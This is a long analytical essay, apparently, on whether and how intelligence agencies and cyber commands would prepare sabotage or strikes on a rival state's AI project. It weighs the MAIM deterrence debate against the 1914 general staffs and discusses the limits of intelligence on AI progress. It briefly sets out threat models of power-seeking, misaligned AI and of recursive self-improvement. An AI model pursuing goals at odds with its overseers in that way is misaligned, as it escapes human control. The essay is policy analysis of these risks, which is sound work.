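# Intelligence agencies and cyber commands as the war-planning staffs of an AI crisis

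## Acting against a rival AI project, and who would prepare it

A rival AI project is another state's effort, public or private, to build artificial intelligence that a government thinks could endanger it or shift the balance of power. Since 2025 a group of strategists, most of them American, has debated whether a government would forcibly stop such a project in another country through covert disruption, open cyberattack or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. If a government decided to try, a few permanent bodies would already have done much of the preparation. Intelligence agencies estimate how far foreign programmes have got. Cyber commands, the military organisations that operate against foreign computer networks, develop ways to disrupt those programmes, and military planners turn these into options for leaders. In a crisis over AI, these agencies would act as war-planning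 staffs, the permanent bodies that prepare military options in peacetime and advise leaders on them in a crisis.

The projects that worry strategists most aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as AI that performs at human levels on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence would be far more capable than either definition requires.

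### Two reasons to stop a rival

One fear is that the rival's project will succeed and give the rival decisive power. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors, which design better ones in turn. A country that began one a few months ahead of its rivals might end it with a lead they could not close, inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone could answer them. In the gravest case, advanced AI might disarm a nuclear power by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible a missile defence that lets nothing through.

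Many analysts doubt this. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that an attempt to disable a whole nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that a country that falls behind may be able to steal the leader's model. But in a crisis, governments would act on what they believed. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded worry about a first strike could make a state quick to attack.

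The other fear is that the rival loses control of its system. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this does not show them why the system behaves that way or what it will do in a new setting. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would endanger every country, including its maker's allies. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down. Four days later, just after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that the two had agreed to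 "joint guardrails" for AI.

How a government acts against a rival AI project depends on what it fears. If it fears falling behind, stealing the rival's model or speeding up its own work may serve it as well as wrecking the model. A government that fears loss of control gains less from theft, which only puts the dangerous system in two places, and may prefer an agreement to slow down. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found this split in six runs of a crisis exercise at the research institute RAND. Participants who worried more about China's lead than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who stressed safety would have given up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a compatible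 result with game theory. Conditions for cooperation can appear once his model of the race includes risks such as misuse and misalignment.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, turned these fears into a forecast and a policy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They forecast that a state seeking sole possession of superintelligence will provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project before it succeeds. Rivals will be able to do so because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. A state that foresees this will not try. The possible actions range from covert disruption of a model's training, through open cyberattack,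 to physical attack on data centres as a last resort. This deterrence works only if rivals can see roughly what a project is doing and can disrupt it if they choose. The state running the project must also know what conduct would bring an attack and believe that the attacker would accept the risk of war. To secure these conditions, the three propose that governments agree on ladders of escalation, discuss their red lines, allow verification, and avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic step.

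Wildeford and Delaney replied that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who sent it. An AI project advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and some of the work may be hidden. Sabotage might also fail, since a government can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Their most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be credible. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American project would have to take that into account, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected them to hold back, the threat would not deter the American project.

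Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival disrupts the project as soon as it looks like an imminent threat, so nobody needs to trace an attack to its source or protect forces for retaliation. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The start of a recursion would be a sufficient threshold, since on most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Vaguer warnings can work too. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to test how destructive an attack would have to be. A state that continued anyway would have to spend heavily on hardening its facilities, and its rivals would take this as proof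 of its intentions.

This is a good reply on red lines but a much weaker one on credibility. Hendrycks and Khoja use a nuclear threat to show that vague warnings deter, but Wildeford and Delaney use essentially the same threat to show why China might not dare to act. The precedent Hendrycks and Khoja offer is American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the case is little guide to an attack on a country that has them.

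They also call the scheme "preemption", but preemptive action strikes at an attack that a government believes is imminent, while preventive action strikes at a danger it expects later. Sabotaging a project that has attacked nobody, and that may be a year or more from producing anything decisive, is preventive. It becomes preemptive only for someone who accepts Hendrycks and Khoja's further claim that a rival with sole control of superintelligence is itself an imminent threat. Rendall and colleagues treat the matter as preventive war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Yet they recall that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think visible signs of an intelligence explosion in the rival's systems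 would make such a gamble much more likely. Somebody would have to judge whether those signs were real, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

Later critics have mostly turned to defence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a standing threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence would be destabilising. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. He wants both governments to pledge not to attack each other's AI, and wants the American AI industry dispersed and hardened so that attacking it would not be worthwhile. His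 RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. Mazarr thus sees hardened data centres as a source of stability, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja see them as a possible sign of a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise the possibility that projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, which would leave a government still committed to MAIM with only the threat of missiles.

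Delaney has estimated the probability of the forecast with China as the attacker. He gives about 70 per cent to the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Given that, he puts about 60 per cent on Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and, given both, about 60 per cent on the United States backing down. Multiplying these gives roughly 25 per cent for all three. These are one analyst's estimates, and he treats the premises as largely independent, although he notes that China's willingness to attack would depend on how it expected Washington to respond. He finds the logic of attacking strong, but he is less confident in the second premise because attacks may be "psychologically and institutionally difficult" to begin.

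### The offices behind "the state"

The word "institutionally" is rare in this debate, where the actor is nearly always a whole country. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the development of AGI could "tempt states to resort to war". Delaney acknowledges that he treats the United States and China as "unified actors making coherent decisions", and when he qualifies this for the American case, he mentions private AI companies but not agencies. The simplification is reasonable for a theory of deterrence between countries, but it leaves out what people inside a government would have done before the president or the party leadership took up the question.

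Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to saying which office would prepare action against a rival AI project. Replying to critics who doubted that governments would have the foresight to act, they argue that people in the intelligence community need little excuse to spy on rival AI development, and that "cyber command" needs little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres, because such work "is their mandate even in low-stakes situations." They infer this from what these organisations exist to do, and cite no document showing that anyone has prepared such attacks. If the inference is right, preparation could be well advanced before any political decision. Delaney suggests that governments draw up "contingency war plans" so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project, but he does not discuss who would write them.

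The RAND exercise suggests, on a small scale, how the question might reach senior officials. The players met under a simulated National Security Advisor, the president's chief foreign and military aide. They began with US intelligence reports that China's leadership had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. They then discussed courses of action that, in the scenario, their staffs had presented to them, and recommended one for the president. The players had to judge whether the technical claims behind the warning were true, and how much time they thought they had depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues report would have required "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes". Players in a game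 risk nothing, so their boldness is poor evidence of what officials would do, but it is more realistic that both the warning and the options came from outside the group.

The staffs would bring access and contingency plans. Access is an existing ability to enter a foreign computer system, whether to spy or to cause damage. It has to be in place before the crisis, and outsiders have no easy way to tell which use a government intends. A contingency plan is a plan that staff officers write in advance for a military operation that leaders may never order. Armed forces write many of them, and the existence of one is no evidence that a government intends to carry it out.

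### The hypothesis

The hypothesis to test is that whoever alone holds the estimate, the access and the plan can narrow what elected leaders believe is possible. Leaders rely on the estimate to judge whether there is a danger and how long they have. What an agency can already reach determines which actions are available at short notice, and the plan determines how the choice is presented to leaders. A president who doubts the estimate would need a second one from people who can see the same secret intelligence. A president who wants something milder than the plan would need someone able to work it out in days, and one who wants to wait may be told that the access will not last. This narrowing can happen without anyone lying or wanting a war. It can also work against action, for example when an agency that values a source of intelligence reports that no operation is feasible.

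The hypothesis depends heavily on the word "alone". It is much weaker if separate offices make competing estimates, if the people who control the access do not also write the options, or if civilians have examined the plans beforehand.

No government is publicly known to have a plan for stopping a rival AI project. Mazarr (2026) judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of attacks on rival AI projects. Later that year, some people publicly called for the United States to start preparing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins 2026) reported one such call. These calls suggest that the people making them think too little planning has happened, though an outsider could hardly know. Governments keep war plans secret, so their silence is weak evidence in either direction. Any claim about AI therefore has to be inferred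 from the public record of the law, the organisation of the agencies and their conduct in other crises. The hypothesis draws on a comparison with the general staffs of 1914, whose plans left civilian ministers with fewer choices than they had supposed.

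## How the general staffs of 1914 limited civilian choice

The general staffs of 1914, made up of career officers, planned their armies' wars. Much of their work concerned mobilisation, which meant calling up reservists, equipping them and carrying them to the frontier by rail. Mobilisation could multiply an army's strength in about two weeks, so ordering it was among the most serious steps a government could take short of war. Monarchs and ministers gave the order, but the officers had decided long before what would happen after it was given.

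Four things gave the staffs a hold over the politicians. Only the staffs had the plans, and only they could judge the timetables. In the monarchies they could speak to the sovereign without going through the ministers responsible for foreign policy. They also had professional reasons to prefer attack. All four were strongest in Germany. Historians still dispute how much they contributed to the outbreak of war, and the encyclopaedia article *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (1914-1918-online) describes each consensus so far as "fragile and short-lived".

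### Plans that ministers had not seen

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Under the plan that Alfred von Schlieffen drew up as chief of the General Staff, most of the army would cross neutral Belgium, defeat France in a few weeks, and then turn on Russia, which needed longer to mobilise. For years the staff also kept a plan ready for sending the main force east, but it dropped that plan in 1913. After that, the German government had no prepared way to fight Russia without attacking France.

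By 1914 the German general staff had made an eastern campaign look worse than it was. In 1912 Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, complained that the Schlieffen Plan gave it too little help against Russia. The staff responded with a war game in which Germany sent its full strength east and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine. According to a 2021 summary of the political scientist Jack Snyder's article *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984), the officers rigged the game by adding Belgian and Dutch troops to the French attack and cutting the German defence to an unrealistic size. Games played around 1900 had shown that even a small German force could hold off the French.

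Germany's civilian leaders knew that the army meant to march through Belgium. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor until 1909, deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he found out, and Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary in 1914, dropped the subject after one memorandum from Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke. But they did not know that special units were to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège by surprise as soon as Germany mobilised. The whole advance depended on the city's rail junction, and the army needed to capture its bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could prepare. Van Evera (1984) reports in *The Cult of the Offensive* that the staff kept this part of the plan so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly even the Kaiser did not know of it. Bethmann learned of it only when there was no time left to change it.

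The Liège operation removed the pause between mobilising and fighting. Other armies could, in principle, mobilise and then wait behind their frontiers while diplomats talked, but the German army could not. Its troops entered Luxembourg on 1 August, the day Germany ordered full mobilisation. A chancellor who had not heard of the Liège operation could hardly warn other governments how little time they would have. Van Evera suspects this is partly why Berlin never gave a clear warning, though he admits he is guessing. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw nothing unreasonable in Russia mobilising as a precaution, and British diplomats spent the last days of peace on schemes that assumed talks could continue after the armies had mobilised.

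### Timetables that ministers could not check

On 28 July 1914 the Russian government announced that it would mobilise the next day against Austria-Hungary alone, to back up its warning that Russia would fight if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia. Officers told the civilians only then that no plan for a partial mobilisation existed. One general later called the idea "pure improvisation". The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, warned the tsar that after a partial mobilisation it would take a long time to restore normal conditions for any further one. General Yanushkevich told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that once the partial mobilisation had begun, a general one "could not be put into operation". If they were right, Russia would face Germany with its railways in confusion. That left the government to choose between backing down and mobilising against both Germany and Austria-Hungary,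 and on 30 July it chose to mobilise.

Neither the tsar nor Sazonov could test what the officers said. Van Evera cites work suggesting that the officers exaggerated the difficulties, and refers readers to Dominic Lieven, a historian of imperial Russia, for another view. Van Evera's own explanation is that the officers expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and so thought a partial mobilisation dangerous. Civilians might use a finished plan for one, so it was safer not to write it. Van Evera infers this from what the officers said on related subjects, since there is little direct evidence of their reasons, but it would account for both the missing plan and the officers' alarm when ministers asked for it.

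A similar scene took place in Berlin on 1 August. A report from London suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that "it cannot be done". Nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, he said, and the Kaiser would get "a disorganized mob of armed men" without supplies. Many historians think that he too exaggerated. To the extent that he was right, it was because his own staff had dropped its plan for an eastern deployment the year before. The London report soon turned out to be a misunderstanding, so his answer probably did not change the course of the war, but nobody in the room knew that at the time.

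Staffs also supplied the figures that made delay look unacceptable. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet that once Germany had begun to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Ministers could not calculate such a figure themselves, and other soldiers might have given them a less frightening one. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, at one point thought Germany could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first, though at other times he too favoured moving quickly.

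Scholars disagree about how seriously the soldiers took these short delays. Snyder argues that no army believed a lead of two days would win the war, since all of them assembled their troops well back from the frontier to guard against surprise. Van Evera thinks most leaders believed a lead of one to three days would matter. He also shows that the first mover could gain two to four days at most, because rivals noticed most secret preparations within six to eighteen hours and decided how to respond within a day or two.

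### A direct line to the monarch

The chief of the German General Staff did not answer to the chancellor and could report to the Kaiser without him present. Only the Kaiser therefore had authority over both military plans and foreign policy, and he was poorly equipped to reconcile them.

On 8 December 1912 Wilhelm II met his military and naval chiefs in what historians call the "War Council". Moltke told him that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. The navy said it was not ready, and the Kaiser reluctantly agreed to wait. Bethmann, who was responsible for German foreign policy, heard about the meeting some days later. The historian Marc Trachtenberg describes his reaction in an essay for the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). In a memorandum of 14 December Bethmann recorded telling the war minister and the head of the navy office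 that their new armament proposals looked "entirely unfeasible", and that they must not commit themselves "behind my back with His Majesty".

The German historian Fritz Fischer believed that the council had in effect decided on a war and that Bethmann, the chancellor, accepted the decision afterwards. Trachtenberg checked the documents behind this claim and found that they do not support it, and Bethmann's memorandum does not read as if he had accepted such a decision. Access to the Kaiser let the soldiers make their case first and without Bethmann present, but he could still object once he knew.

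Russia's generals persuaded the foreign minister, Sazonov, instead of bypassing him. They warned both him and the tsar about partial mobilisation, and Sazonov then asked the tsar for general mobilisation. Hearing the military argument from his chief diplomat probably made it harder for the tsar to resist.

Generals could also mislead rulers about how ready they thought their armies were. General de Castelnau, Joffre's deputy, assured French political leaders in July 1914 that strategically there would never be a better moment for war, but he privately believed that the army would be in better shape in a year. According to Trachtenberg, Sukhomlinov took a hard line in official meetings but made sure, through informal channels, that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was.

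### Why the plans called for attack

By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet every continental army planned to attack. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, thought he could prove by arithmetic that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the margin rises to 10,000. Foch did not account for the attackers walking across open ground while the defenders fired from a trench.

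In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Snyder traces armies' preference for attack to their interests as organisations. Officers train for war and come to expect it, so they are drawn to striking before an enemy grows stronger. Planning an attack also lets them settle the sequence of events in advance and improvise less. An offensive war leaves diplomats the smallest role, and the promise of a quick, easy victory helps an army's standing and budget. Snyder argues that such biases make war more likely even when a country only wants to defend itself.

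Soldiers had not always had this preference. Moltke's uncle, also called Helmuth von Moltke, had led the German staff to its victories over Austria and France and did not believe anyone could plan a whole campaign in advance. For a war on two fronts, he later planned to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Van Evera thinks Germany should have kept this plan. But after Schlieffen took over in 1891, the staff would not consider it, although his own war games showed that the French could use their railways to defeat the large offensive he was planning.

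French officers favoured attack partly because it required the long-service army they wanted. Republican politicians distrusted the officer corps, especially after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had wrongly convicted a Jewish captain of treason, and they cut military service to two years. Everyone in the debate agreed that short-service conscripts and reservists could defend France but could not carry out an offensive. In 1911 Joffre and his allies used the offensive doctrine against General Michel, the commander-in-chief, who proposed to defend the Belgian border with the help of reservists. They had him dismissed, Joffre took his place, and in 1913 three-year service returned.

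Russia's planners disagreed about where to attack. General Danilov of the general staff wanted to march on Germany, because he thought Russia would be lost if France fell. General Alekseyev and the commanders in the south-west wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both had powerful supporters, and Snyder argues that no civilian had the authority to choose between them. The army therefore adopted both offensives and gave neither enough troops. Rivalry between planners does not help a government if nobody in it is able to judge their competing plans.

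### The argument that the staffs helped cause the war

Snyder and Van Evera published overlapping arguments in the same issue of *International Security*. Snyder thinks that armies generally favour the offensive, and that this tendency became extreme before 1914 because relations between soldiers and civilians had broken down. This left governments with offensive plans that did not suit their policies. German diplomacy, for example, sought small gains through pressure, but the army could not mobilise as a threat without starting a European war.

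Van Evera is more interested in the effects of the belief in attack than in its origins. If conquest is easy, a country that mobilises a day late may lose a province, and a neighbour's new railway can threaten its survival. Governments then have reason to move early and in secret. He finds this reasoning throughout the crisis. Yanushkevich justified general mobilisation by arguing that Germany wanted war at once, before Russia's armaments programme was complete, and that leaving the German frontier open therefore invited disaster. In Van Evera's terms, Russia was trying to preempt a preventive war. Russia had good reason for this fear. According to Jagow, Moltke told him in May 1914 that Russia would be too strong in two or three years, and proposed that Jagow pursue a policy aimed at provoking a war soon.

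On this view, the plans were rigid for the same reason. Officers prepared only the moves they thought prudent, and few moves seemed prudent when they feared that any unguarded frontier would invite invasion. The same fear made last-minute changes seem reckless, which in Van Evera's words "gave planners greater power to bind statesmen" to what they had already prepared. He argues that if leaders had known how strong the defence was, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed minor and soon been forgotten.

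Van Evera attributes a lot to one mistaken belief, and some of his own evidence complicates his argument. He shows that presidents, deputies and newspapers were as keen on the offensive as the generals. A minister who shared the staff's beliefs might have ordered the same mobilisation even if he had written the timetable himself. Snyder's version is therefore more useful for judging whether planners limit what civilians can choose, because he traces the plans to the interests of the people who wrote them. Van Evera is also more cautious about the consequences than his conclusion suggests. He calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure" and thinks historians have exaggerated the role of Russia's inflexible plans.

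### Trachtenberg's reply, and what survives it

Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed the politicians, and says this story has always been popular because it absolves political leaders of blame. He thinks the leaders understood the danger of mobilising and accepted it. On 24 and 25 July, several days before the argument about partial mobilisation, the Russian government approved extensive preparations to help the army mobilise faster later. It tried to keep them secret, which it would have had no reason to do if it had thought them harmless. The Russians also knew why Germany would have to respond. The Schlieffen Plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation made it less likely to work. When German generals demanded action at the end of July, they were largely reacting to reports of these preparations.

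Van Evera also treats the secrecy as evidence that leaders believed in the value of a head start. Both readings can be right, since a government can hope to gain from a secret step and know that it is dangerous. Russian ministers knew they were running a serious risk of war, but probably did not know how quickly it would come. German troops would cross a frontier on the day Germany mobilised, and Van Evera cites evidence that Sazonov had formed the opposite impression from his talks with German officials.

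Other historians describe a war that politicians chose to risk. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, writes that Bethmann took a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the Balkans, and accepting that it might become a continental one, in the hope of splitting the Entente of France, Russia and Britain. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, concludes that German leaders kept control of events and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who answered Trachtenberg in the same forum, think he is much too easy on Germany, but they too treat its part in the war as a deliberate choice.

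Trachtenberg nonetheless calls "largely correct" the older argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have led to a settlement. But he adds that governments had begun to take a settlement seriously only because armies were preparing to fight.

How much Russia's missing plan mattered depends on how Berlin reacted to partial mobilisation. Van Evera believes that Germany decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilisation. If so, a workable plan for one would not have saved the peace. In Trachtenberg's account, the news persuaded Bethmann that the Russians were not bluffing, as he had thought, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation. If Trachtenberg is right, a Russian government that could have stopped at partial mobilisation might have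 gained time for Bethmann's demand, and a British offer of mediation, to have some effect. Some evidence counts against this, since Jagow had told the Russians on 29 July that Germany would have to mobilise in response even to a partial measure. Trachtenberg meant his account to restore responsibility to the politicians, but it also gives the best reason for thinking that the lack of a plan made a difference.

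Civilian leaders in 1914 could choose war or back down. When they looked for an option in between, they found that their officers had not prepared one, and they had hours or days to decide what to do instead. The stronger claim, that the staffs dragged unwilling governments into war, does not hold up well. The civilians were partly to blame for their lack of options. Bülow and Jagow had years to question the march through Belgium, and Snyder thinks they let it pass because a quick, decisive war appealed to them too.

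The staffs also influenced the choices that politicians made freely. Bethmann later admitted that German policy had reflected the military's claim that war was "still possible without defeat, but not in two years". He chose to risk war, but he relied on the soldiers' estimate of the chances. Soldiers in other countries were offering similar advice, though the staffs could not all have been right. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, treats it as a paradox that every continental great power saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war.

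French ministers, by contrast, kept control over the timing of mobilisation, even though their officers were as devoted to the offensive as any in Europe. Joffre pressed the government hard, but he had to make his case to a cabinet. The cabinet put off full mobilisation until Germany had sent ultimatums to Russia and France, so that Germany would take the blame.

The four features can be turned into a checklist for any body that prepares military action:

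1. Sole possession of the plans. Has anyone outside the body read them in full, and does a usable alternative exist? It is not enough to know the outline, as German ministers knew about Belgium but not about Liège.
2. A timetable that only the staff can read. When the body reports that a smaller step is impossible, or that time is running out, can anyone else check? For cyber operations the nearest counterpart to the railway schedule is access that may be lost if leaders wait.
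3. Direct access to the leader. Do the officials responsible for foreign policy hear the advice at the same time as the leader does, and can they answer it?
4. A professional preference. What does the body gain from the course it recommends? In 1914 its interests favoured attack, whereas a modern intelligence agency may also have reasons to hold back.

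## Who judges how close a rival AI project is

In the RAND exercise, players were simply told that China's leaders had decided on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Real analysts would have to draw that conclusion from separate judgments about what the leaders had decided, how capable Chinese systems already were, and how fast they were improving. The twelve-month figure would probably influence a president's decision most, because a president who accepts such a deadline has already accepted much of the case for acting. German leaders in 1914 chose to risk war partly because their generals thought the odds would turn against them within two years.

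### What outsiders can see

Data centres are the easiest part of a rival AI project to watch. A frontier data centre is large, needs a great deal of power and cooling, and takes months to build, so satellites can follow its construction. Trade records and smuggling cases help show roughly how many chips a country has. An AI Frontiers article lists chips, data centres and computing power as the main indicators in the MAIM proposal, and recommends adding energy and talent. This evidence helps in estimating how much computing power a government or company could put into a project, but it does not show what the computers are doing.

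Published models are better evidence, because analysts can test them. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, counts seven leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so an American agency can measure what these models can do without spies. In February 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5, which scored just behind the American models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. GLM-5 was compatible with chips from China's Huawei, so an estimate that counted only American chips in China would have missed some of the computing power available for such models.

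A model's test score can overstate or understate its developer's abilities. Remler describes Chinese efforts to train on the outputs of better American models, which reproduces their abilities at a fraction of the cost. A high score may then exaggerate what the developer could do without a better model to copy. But if a company keeps its best system private, the score of its published model understates what the company can do.

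Progress in algorithms is harder to see than progress in hardware, and can matter as much, but satellites can't photograph new model designs or ways of learning from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with less money and much less infrastructure than American frontier models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers. *The Cipher Brief* inferred that the intelligence agencies had given no warning of what DeepSeek had achieved. That is plausible but not certain, since officials can be surprised by something an analyst has already reported.

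American companies have since shown how much a developer can hide. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been privately discussing AI's progress against encryption since the summer. A foreign analyst who judged American AI that autumn by the models on sale would have missed a capability of great interest to any intelligence service. American analysts who study China through its published models could make the same mistake.

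### False alarms and missed warnings

AI Frontiers argues that these gaps are a reason not to rely on MAIM, because a government that threatens to sabotage dangerous projects has to recognise them. In a false alarm, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. In a missed warning, the agencies might overlook a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence with nobody trying to stop it.

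False alarms are a particular problem when the real event is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival is close to a breakthrough in 50 out of every 1,000 situations that analysts examine, and that the analysts recognise 90 per cent of the real cases but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. They will catch 45 real cases and raise 95 false alarms, so only about one alarm in three will be right. They can reduce the false alarms by demanding more evidence, but then they will miss more of the real cases. A government that thinks missing a real case would be fatal will press them to accept weaker evidence, which will lead to more false alarms.

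AI Frontiers also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too fast for agencies to confirm. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack at once, and waiting looks dangerous if it believes the rival is making the same calculation. AI development is also spread across many companies and sites. Chinese spies may have an easier task than American ones, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its work, so it may raise tensions. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that understated its progress.

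Hendrycks and Khoja claim that superintelligence would take months or years to emerge from an intelligence recursion. If they are right, agencies would have time to check a first report. But a recursion would begin inside a company, on computers that were already running, so outsiders might notice nothing unusual. The easiest evidence to collect is therefore better for ruling out a dangerous project than for confirming one. A country without enough chips and power probably cannot run a recursion, although DeepSeek showed that "enough" may be less than analysts assume. To confirm that a recursion had started, an agency would probably need a source inside the laboratory or its networks, and very few people in government could check what that source reported.

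### From the collectors to the president

Several American agencies would gather the evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and collects intelligence from foreign computer networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources, who might include an engineer at a foreign laboratory, and has a large staff of analysts. The National Reconnaissance Office runs the spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets their images. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, and a proposed Pentagon cell on adversary AI would add more specialists. On important questions, the National Intelligence Council, which works for the director of national intelligence, can combine the agencies' views in a National Intelligence Estimate, where agencies can also record their dissent.

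Several bodies can examine the same claim, which in principle is much better than the German arrangement in 1914. But their views may not be independent. If one intercepted message is the only evidence from inside a Chinese laboratory, five agencies can agree about it and all be wrong. The NSA would know most about how far to trust the message, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces.

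The director of national intelligence, who heads this system, now also has a part in making AI policy. In October 2026 President Trump chose the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump said would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026), so he is likely to depend on specialists for technical judgments. In a crisis, he might both oversee the estimate and advise on the response, which would make it harder for the president to tell the evidence from the recommendation.

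Other intelligence chiefs have strong public views. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, according to a machine-written OECD summary, *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Someone who holds that view can still report the evidence fairly, but the view is a reason to want people outside the agencies to check the reporting.

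Public assessments of Chinese models could provide part of that check, but few exist. Remler found that by June 2026 the Department of Commerce had published only three, all weeks or months after the model's release and after the department's staff had finished the technical analysis. He describes an "analytical vacuum" and blames it partly on Western researchers' preoccupation with American systems. Secret assessments may be better, but outsiders cannot use them. Remler wants Commerce to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each release and the Department of Energy to set up a classified testing programme.

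He also argues that analysts should measure what Chinese systems can do, not only how far they trail American ones. This matters for preventive action because a system six months behind the leader may already have passed the point that a government considers dangerous, or may be nowhere near it.

### Who has the expertise

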